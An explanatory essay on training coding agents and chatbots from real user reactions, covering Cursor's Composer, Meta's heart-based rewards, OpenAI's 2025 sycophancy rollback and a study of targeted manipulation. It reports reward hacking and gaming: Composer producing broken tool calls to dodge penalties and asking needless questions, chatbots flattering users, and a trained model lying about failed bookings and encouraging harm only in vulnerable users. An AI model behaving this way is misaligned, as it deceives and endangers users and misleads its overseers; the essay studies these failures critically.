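Composer is Cursor's coding agent. A user tells it in ordinary language what to build or fix, and it reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explained that the user is the hardest part to simulate, so Cursor had begun to train Composer on real users' responses as well.

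In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text and code, from people's use of the current version. It converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model's parameters and runs automated tests to check that the model hasn't become worse. If the model passes, Cursor releases it as a new checkpoint. The process takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, meaning that it comes from the same version of the model that is being updated. The rewards are still noisy, so each update needs a large amount of data.

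Cursor has not published the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. It also measures whether those edits persist in the user's code. The table shows the results of A/B tests on Composer 1.5.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay in responding | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't give the starting rates or the number of users. If 80 of every 100 edits had persisted before, a relative increase of 2.28% would bring the number to about 82. This gain is modest, but it could add up if later checkpoints brought similar ones. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 came out in the same month and that Cursor later replaced it with Composer 2.5. Both are based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so the figures for Composer 1.5 may not apply to them.

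### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, and chatbots trained on user reactions also do it.

Composer acts through tool calls, which are instructions to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

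In an invented example, Composer attempts 100 hard tasks and makes valid calls in 90 of them. Ten of those 90 attempts succeed, for a reward of 1 each, and 80 fail, for a reward of −1 each. Cursor discards the other ten attempts because they contain broken calls. The average reward for a valid attempt is (10 − 80) / 90, or about −0.78, so training makes such attempts less likely. Nothing makes broken calls less likely, so their share grows. Composer's average score across all tasks also improves, because fewer failures remain in the data.

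Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If each broken call gets −1, it scores worse on average than a valid attempt, which occasionally succeeds. BanditNet prevents a similar problem, in which a network could improve its estimated score by avoiding every action in the log.

The other case involved clarifying questions. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write. If a risky edit has a 30% chance of earning 1 and a 70% chance of earning −1, it is worth −0.4 on average. Asking the user a question is worth 0, so training favours the question even when the request is clear. Jackson and colleagues say that this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward. Left alone, it would have sharply reduced the share of responses that contained edits.

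Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but it hasn't published the new formula. Tab's illustrative reward also gives 0 for doing nothing. This is useful in Tab because nobody has asked for a suggestion, whereas Composer's users have asked for an edit.

This repair required a judgement about safety as well as productivity. A good agent should ask before deleting files or making an edit it doesn't have enough information to get right. A reward based only on edits is the same for such a question as for one that merely puts off the work, so people at Cursor had to decide when the agent was asking too often.

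### Do real users catch reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacking is also "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want working software and will complain or undo the edits if they don't get it. Cursor can then treat each hack as a bug report and fix the reward.

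The two Composer cases support this only in part. Users would eventually notice an agent that kept asking questions or failing to run commands. But their displeasure didn't correct the model automatically, because the reward either left out the relevant examples or gave them no penalty. Engineers had to find the problem and change the rules.

The argument is much weaker for faults that users don't notice. Suppose Composer writes a search box for a shop's website, and the code pastes whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. Ordinary searches work, but an attacker can copy the customer records by typing text that the database treats as part of the command, an attack called SQL injection. If the programmer tests the box with a few product names, keeps the code and thanks the agent, every response Cursor measures will be favourable.

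Code often works without being secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote for its tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading models on 450 tasks and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure. That benchmark drew its tasks from known types of vulnerability, so its result doesn't measure the failure rate in everyday programming, but it suggests that a user who checks only whether the program runs will miss many flaws.

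Programmers say they seldom check whether suggested edits are secure. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, including 241 professional developers, about editors that suggest the next edit, such as Cursor. Although 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3% said they explicitly checked whether suggested code was secure, and 32.0% said they skimmed suggestions or rarely examined them closely.

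People can miss security flaws even when they know that security matters. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks and had them use Copilot for only one. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Copilot helped them write working code but didn't make it significantly more secure. Only two participants mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and many didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. The study used an older model, GPT-4o, so newer ones might do better, but the result also depends on which flaws people can recognise.

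### Security flaws in code that people kept

If acceptance were a good label for security, accepted code would have fewer flaws than rejected code. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) provide data for a rough test in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers collected 675 security-related pull requests written by AI agents and checked the code before and after each change with a scanner, a program that looks for known risky patterns.

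Their figures for the five agents imply that the scanner found a new problem in about 51 of 354 accepted requests (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). On this measure, a model trained to get its requests accepted would have learned almost nothing about avoiding flaws. Some rejected requests had very large numbers of warnings, including the one with the most, so reviewers may catch extreme cases. Others failed for unrelated reasons, such as inactivity or missing tests. Maintainers reviewing pull requests are probably more careful than a programmer pressing Tab, so the result is more worrying for a signal like Cursor's.

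Persistence is a better measure than acceptance if people later remove bad code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems introduced in 302,600 AI-written changes to 6,299 public projects, including changes made with Cursor. Most of the problems made code harder to maintain, but 22,687 concerned security. The assistants introduced about 1.5 security problems for each one they fixed. Of all the problems tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, and the share was almost the same for those more than nine months old. In a manually checked sample of the scanner's warnings, about 86% were real problems.

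Most of the problems eventually disappeared, though sometimes only because someone deleted or rewrote the file. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. In Microsoft's data-formulator project, Copilot added code vulnerable to SQL injection, and the code stayed there for several weeks. Under a reward based on the first hour, that code would have counted as a success long before anyone removed it. Cursor could wait longer for its labels, as banks wait for chargebacks, but it would lose the on-policy data that its five-hour cycle provides.

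Other studies are more favourable to AI-written code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found risky patterns in 2.9% of pull requests from five agents and 4.6% of human ones. For Cursor, one of the five, the figure was 1.6%, and maintainers reverted 11.4% of its merged requests within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of human ones. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools. Pattern matching misses many flaws, and people may give agents easier tasks, but these results are a reason not to assume that AI-written code is generally worse than human code.

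AI-written code may also last longer. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects. With each pull request weighted equally, lines from agents had a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given time an unchanged agent-written line was 17% less likely to be modified than an unchanged human-written one. The result depended on the agent, the date and the method of comparison. The researchers returned to the problem in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). A line may last because it is good or because nobody has looked at it again.

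These comparisons with human programmers don't support Cursor's argument. Agents could write safer code than people on average even if users accepted and kept the agents' insecure edits as often as their secure ones. In that case, more training on acceptance and persistence would make the code more acceptable to users without making it more secure.

Some problems build up too slowly for any single response to reveal them. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that didn't. The adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but this gain vanished after two months. Automated code-quality warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers found that these problems slowed later work. The projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, before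 the company released the Tab and Composer models described here, so the study can't show how training on user responses affected code quality. It does show that programmers can welcome changes that make their own work harder a few months later.

### Adding a security check to the reward

Coding agents can also copy a flaw that stays in a project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave leading agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. The effect was much smaller for new web applications, where insecure neighbouring programs lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4% compared with having no neighbours. If users keep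 the copied flaw too, the training data gains another example of the flaw being accepted.

The same experiments suggest a way to improve the reward. When the researchers asked agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. A developer could therefore have a model or a scanner inspect each edit and reduce the reward when it finds a flaw, even if the user was satisfied. GitHub already trains Copilot's next-edit model with a grader meant to judge the quality of suggestions, but a grader protects against security flaws only if its designers make it check for them.

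Such a check would supply an explicit judgement missing from users' responses, but a model could learn to exploit it too. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into needlessly small functions to improve its complexity score. A model penalised by a scanner might likewise learn to write flaws in forms the scanner doesn't recognise, and satisfied users would be unlikely to report them.

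## User reactions as rewards for chatbots

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice often has no quick way to check the answer. Chatbot companies still record how users react. Some press a thumbs-up or a heart, some keep talking or leave, and many write back to say what was wrong. In the earlier triple, the conversation so far is the situation x, the chatbot's answer is the action a, and the user's reaction is the consequence r.

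Cursor trains its coding models directly on users' responses. Chatbot developers more often train a reward model first, a network that predicts how a user would react to an answer. The chatbot can then practise on many answers that no user sees, with the predicted reaction as its reward. This method is fast, but the chatbot can learn to exploit any mistake in the predictions.

### Meta's heart reactions

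Han and colleagues built such a system at Meta and called the method Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback (RLUF). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who left them tended to come back. They looked at whether new users were still active in their second week, controlling for factors such as how many prompts each person sent on the first day. When the share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same increase in thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for the same increase in thumbs-down ratings. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have both left more hearts and returned more often.

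A random sample of a million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million answers in which 100,000 had one. Raising the share from 0.1% to 10% inflates every prediction, because it multiplies the odds of a heart by

(0.1 / 0.9) / (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111.

An answer with a true chance of 0.1% now appears to have a 10% chance, and one with a true chance of 0.2% appears to have about an 18% chance. The answers stay in the same order, which is what matters for choosing between them.

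The eight-billion-parameter reward model took as input up to ten turns of conversation, plus the user's latest message and the chatbot's answer. The researchers tested it on 5,000 later conversations. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

Most answers without a heart came from people who never press the button, so a missing heart is weak evidence of dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a recorded reaction as the product of two events, since the user must like the answer and must also bother to react:

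P(reaction) = P(like) × P(react | like).

Suppose 90% of users like a clear explanation of a tax form, and one in 1,000 users who like it leaves a heart. The explanation then gets a heart 0.09% of the time. If 60% like a warm goodbye, and four in 1,000 of them leave a heart, the goodbye gets one 0.24% of the time. A reward model that predicts hearts perfectly will score the goodbye higher, even though fewer users like it. Dividing each rate by the chance that a user who likes the reply leaves a heart would correct the order, as a similar adjustment does for search clicks, but there is no obvious way to measure that chance.

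Hearts also come from separate conversations, while reward models usually learn from two answers to the same prompt. To see how much this mattered, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons, threw away one answer from each pair and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. The labels came from people asked to compare answers, so the test didn't account for users who like an answer but don't react to it.

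The reward model predicted the effect of past updates well. Han and colleagues scored ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But none of the ten versions had trained on the heart score, so none had learned to exploit its mistakes.

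### "Bye! Sending Love!"

The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on the predicted hearts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write answers like the one with the highest score. Training also penalised large departures from the model's original behaviour.

Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Their weights were 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The table compares the resulting chatbots. The first row is for the chatbot trained without the heart reward and is based on an assumed rate of exactly 1,000 hearts per million messages.

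| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The live gains were therefore 9.7% and 28%, but hearts were very rare to begin with. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts for the smaller gain, and 187 to 374 for the larger.

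Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts grew. Safety violations rose by about 1.3 points and stayed there. All three versions still had the safety reward, so we can't infer from the figures how a chatbot trained on hearts alone would behave. Han and colleagues found that hearts and safety tended to conflict, partly because users rarely leave a heart on a refusal, even when refusing is right. They tried using a safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the examples and relied on the annotators' safety reward to counteract them.

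The farewells arose because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as the average message to have one. As with the dashboard light in the driving example, the goodbye accompanied the heart but did not cause it. The chatbot began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It answered one greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. When someone typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

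Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high, so that charm can't make up for a useless answer. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different lengths of time. A developer could then see, for example, that goodbyes attract hearts but also end conversations, and give the second effect a negative weight.

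Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Answers stayed about the same length, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. But it sometimes favoured safer conduct. When a user said they were unhappy, it scored an answer that offered sources of support higher than one that only asked what was wrong.

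### CharacterFlywheel and version 12

Meta also makes chatbots that play characters, which users can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. They aimed to increase engagement, which they measured as breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a person used the product, and depth is the average amount of use among people who used it at all.

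Suppose 100 people get a new version for a week, and 20 of them use it on an average day. Breadth, measured daily, is 0.2. If 50 of them use it at some point that week and send 1,000 messages in total, depth is 20 messages per user.

Meta tested each release for seven days against the version it would replace. Seven of the eight releases increased both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

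Version 12 was the exception. In the live test, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. On prompts from the public, a reward model rated its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, while successful releases had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. The new version also used far more emojis.

Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards answers unlike those the reward model had been trained to score, which made the scores unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within that limit and engagement rose again, although one failure and a few successes are weak evidence for an exact threshold.

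The 70.7% appears to come from the model's main reward, not from thumbs or hearts. That reward was trained on paid annotators' choices of the more engaging answer, so version 12 is evidence about the danger of training too hard on any learned reward. It also suggests a limit to Meta's 0.95 correlation for hearts, because a score can predict reactions well across versions that weren't trained on it and then fail for a version trained to raise it.

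The annotators' preferences were hard to predict even without this pressure. One reward model agreed with 54.6% of annotators' choices in a new batch of live chats, barely better than guessing. Training that included the new batch raised agreement to 66.9%. In one A/B test, training the chatbot on prompts from recent conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training it on older prompts, which fits Cursor's reason for using on-policy data.

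### Four biases in users' signals

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, leaving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing feedback. In a small study, the predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up ranked successive versions much as the annotator-trained reward model did. But the researchers decided against using the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they found four biases.

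Users often don't show approval until they get a final answer. If someone asks for help planning a holiday and the chatbot first asks about their budget, they will probably give a thumbs-up only to the finished itinerary. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to score a long answer above a useful question. Composer had the opposite problem and asked too many questions.

People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. This habit produced the goodbyes in Meta's other chatbot. Nie and colleagues say that it encourages flattery, and compare it with a problem OpenAI had with ChatGPT.

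The share of positive ratings varies with the kind of conversation. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 60% when people ask for pictures. A reward model could predict many ratings by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning what makes one reply better than another. Such a model would be of little use for choosing between two replies to the same message, even though it would be accurate on average.

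The last bias comes from earlier in the conversation. A user who was delighted by the third answer may still be in a good mood when rating the fourth. Nie and colleagues found that their models relied too much on signs of satisfaction in earlier messages and too little on the answer being rated.

More ratings of the same kind would reinforce all four biases, so the researchers limited their use of the signals. For each prompt, existing models wrote several candidate answers, and reward models ranked them. The best answer became a training example if its score was high enough. Predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up served only as extra scores in this ranking.

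This limits the damage because it can only select from answers that existing models already write. Repeating the process weakens that protection. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers end with a needless goodbye, and the reward model always prefers one that does. The chance that at least one of N candidates has a goodbye is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᴺ,

which is 34% for N = 4. If the chatbot learns to copy the selected answers exactly, 34% of its next answers will end with a goodbye, and another round raises the share to 81%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats N as a measure of optimisation pressure, because a larger N selects answers with more extreme scores. RLUF also picked the best of four, but over about 10,000 training steps. Other rewards and the penalty for changing too much kept its goodbyes far below the level in this example.

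Meta's approach is more cautious than the one Cursor described in the same month. Nie and colleagues call using such signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. Meta still trained its characters for engagement in other ways. Annotators picked the more engaging answer, and engagement was the main test of each release. Like the viewing that recommenders record, those measures can rise when people are worse off.

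### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines it more narrowly as the tendency to endorse a false belief the user has revealed. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

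OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a chatbot update that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and trying to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that together they may have weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

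Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together, as an invented example shows. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and an honest answer earns the chatbot 0.30 more reward than a flattering one. The thumbs reward narrows this lead by 0.20, and another change narrows it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, and training starts to favour it.

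Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off but did not specifically identify sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process did not test for. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

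The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs reward because it measured much the same thing. It relied on thumbs ratings, comparisons between answers and patterns of use. A user who enjoyed being flattered would have favoured the update in both training and the test. The testers compared the model's behaviour with written principles and their own judgement, so they had a chance of noticing problems that users' approval would hide.

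OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions, which had helped cause the problem, also helped expose it, but only after the update had reached everyone.

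OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try certain updates early. It did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings, which it said were often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Dropping users' ratings might not have been enough to prevent sycophancy, because a company would still have to decide what a supportive answer looks like. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which automated graders replaced human feedback. Training could make the model more sycophantic when the grading rules treated validation, deference or a reluctance to correct the user as signs of supportiveness or courtesy.

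### Singling out vulnerable users

An update that makes a chatbot sycophantic with everyone is fairly easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined whether a chatbot could learn to behave badly only with the users who would reward it for doing so.

The researchers started with a small, safety-trained version of Llama 3 and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. In each round, the chatbot trained on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then held new ones. The researchers chose four situations in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

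| Situation | What improved the simulated user's rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encouragement | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
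| The user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first every simulated user could be exploited, which the researchers considered unrealistic for people seeking emotional support, so they repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify those users from details in their messages and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

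A chatbot can raise its total reward by giving harmful answers only to a small group of users. Suppose it has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are vulnerable. An honest answer has an 80% chance of a thumbs-up from each ordinary user and a 30% chance from each vulnerable one. A harmful answer has a 10% chance from each ordinary user and a 90% chance from each vulnerable one. If each user gets one answer, the expected total is 790 thumbs-ups when every answer is honest, and 802 when only the vulnerable users get harmful answers.

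| Chatbot's behaviour | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from vulnerable users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Harmful with everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Harmful only with vulnerable users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The third chatbot gets the most approval, and an A/B test that counted thumbs would show an improvement of 1.5% over the honest one.

In the experiment, the vulnerable users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues found that the model could still target these users without this clue, as long as something else distinguished them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem, since the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as it had before training.

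Two defences worked poorly. The researchers first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who trusted those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage users from taking their trips instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

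The main limitation is that no real people took part. The researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward harm, and they describe the smoking scenario as unrealistic. They tested the 2% case only for emotional support. Real vulnerable users might give ratings less often or less consistently, and the signal might then be too weak to learn from. Training on real users would have been expensive and, in these situations, hard to justify ethically. The experiment therefore shows that a model trained this way can learn to identify and exploit a small group of users if they reliably reward harm, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots. The same behaviour did appear in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

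Paid annotators can be fooled too. Williams and colleagues cite work by Wen and others in which models learned to persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right. But a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on most annotators. It has much more information about a user, from their messages and stored history.

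### Learning from written corrections

A written comment such as "I asked for a shorter version" gives more information about what was good or bad in an answer than a heart or a thumb does. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such comments in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of messages, users asked again with a correction or clarification, and in 1.25% they gave praise. After the fifth turn, corrections made up 83% of users' messages. These figures are approximate because a language model sorted the messages, but written corrections are clearly far more common than hearts.

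The researchers turned them into training data by a method called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, or RLHI. If a user asked for more statistics, a model rewrote its earlier answer to include them. The rewrite y⁺ and the original y⁻ then formed a pair. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. Training tries to increase

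log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)).

This is zero at the start, when the two models are identical. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, it rises to log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39. The model also received a summary of each user's preferences, based on their past conversations.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which an automated judge preferred each model's answer to the one ChatGPT had originally given.

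| Model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Starting model (Llama 3.1, eight billion parameters) | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without the user's comment | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites that used the comment | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement came without the comments, which added 5.7 points to a gain of 13.8. In a small check, ten people preferred the model trained on rewrites to the starting model 72.6% of the time.

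The corrections were usable only after heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues used existing reward models to discard poor examples, including any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer. Without this step, the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. Variety also helped, since data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten.

The researchers also reported that average accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. For this test they simulated users who pointed out which step in a mathematical solution was wrong. Human annotators had checked every step to identify the errors, so the simulated comments were explicit labels phrased as user feedback. Real users who ask a chatbot for help with mathematics may be unable to find the wrong step.

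Liu and colleagues, who studied dialogues between users and language models, had less success with written feedback. They asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write new answers to prompts that had drawn complaints. It could use the complaint in one version and saw only the original request in the other. They then trained smaller models on the new answers. The table shows scores for one of them, Vicuna-7B, with complaints from WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench has longer and more complex ones.

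| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers and discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaints gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

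The two studies are hard to compare directly. Jin and colleagues filtered their examples heavily, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and judged answers partly by how well they suited a particular user. Liu and colleagues trained only on the new answers and used general benchmarks. Both studies found that a complaint can help, but that much of the gain may come from having a model write a better answer without seeing the complaint.

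The complaints were also hard to find. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every message in conversations they had checked by hand, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its feedback labels were correct.

Users' praise was a less reliable sign of a good answer than expected. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some users had been trying to get round the chatbot's safety rules and praised it when they succeeded. A system that rewards every praised answer would learn to repeat those safety failures.

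Users also complain about refusals that were correct. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on follow-up messages from WildChat, identifies such complaints as a source of wrong labels. These complaints may be a small part of the data, since Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of answers were refusals and that refusals were about as common among criticised answers as among others. But if the few refusals in a log include the ones that matter most for safety, an average over all complaints will hide the harm from mislabelling them.

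A more recent method learns from follow-up messages without a separate reward model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The model then works out how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the complaint first. Let o be the complaint. The training signal for each word is

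log π(word | x, o) − log π(word | x).

Suppose the model had an 80% chance of continuing after "YES", and seeing the complaint first would have cut this to 8%. The signal is log(0.08/0.8), or about −2.3, so training makes the extra words less likely. The word "YES" would have been just as likely with the complaint, so training hardly changes its probability.

This locates the fault much more precisely than a thumbs-down could. The calculation would work the same way if the user had asked for dangerous instructions, received a refusal and replied, "Just tell me." If the complaint made the model less likely to refuse, the words of the refusal would get a negative signal, and training would make such refusals less likely. To prevent this, the developer has to remove the example or override it with a separate safety reward, and both require someone to judge whether the refusal was right.

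## Why some safe behaviour leaves no usable record

A chatbot's log may contain a refusal and an angry reply without any evidence of whether the refusal was right. Driving logs have fewer gaps of this kind, and Waymo's network learned to stop at red lights by imitating recorded drivers. Four conditions account for most of the difference. A network can learn a behaviour from a log if:

- the behaviour occurred while the system was logging,
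- the log includes its consequence,
- the record credits the right action, and
- whoever produced the record could judge the behaviour.

A behaviour that never occurred has a propensity of zero, so the records contain no examples of it to reweight. If the records leave out a behaviour's consequence, engineers have to use a proxy, as they did with health spending. Training can also mistakenly reward a habit that merely accompanies approval, like the goodbyes in Meta's chatbot. Programmers often keep insecure code because they can see that it runs but can't see the flaw.

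Imitation can do without the second condition, but it then depends entirely on the judgement of the person imitated.

### Refusals, unwelcome truths and corrections

Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The refusal scores poorly in the log, as valid refusals did in Meta's heart data, and the log omits the harm it prevented. The requester is also the wrong person to judge the refusal, because a poisoner would call every refusal a mistake.

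Complaints about refusals still have some value. If a chatbot refuses to tell a nurse what dose is fatal when she is asking in order to avoid giving one, her complaint is accurate evidence that it was too cautious, but a poisoner can type the same words. A bank can check its refusals by letting through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. No responsible company would check a chatbot's refusals by answering a random sample of requests for poison recipes, because people could be hurt.

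Telling someone an unwelcome truth often leaves no usable record, mainly because the consequences come later and somewhere else. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a mole that has changed shape, hoping to hear that it is harmless. The honest answer is that they should see a doctor. The user can't judge that answer immediately, and if the doctor finds cancer weeks later, the chatbot company won't have the clinic's records. The company does record the user's relief or disappointment within seconds, and training on such reactions can make a chatbot sycophantic. Logs are more useful when the user can check the answer quickly. For example, a user who is told that a spreadsheet formula is wrong can test it and report the result ten minutes later.

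Mild corrections leave plenty of records, such as those in the WildChat conversations. But a system that rewrites a paragraph on request may behave differently when someone tries to stop a long task it has nearly finished.

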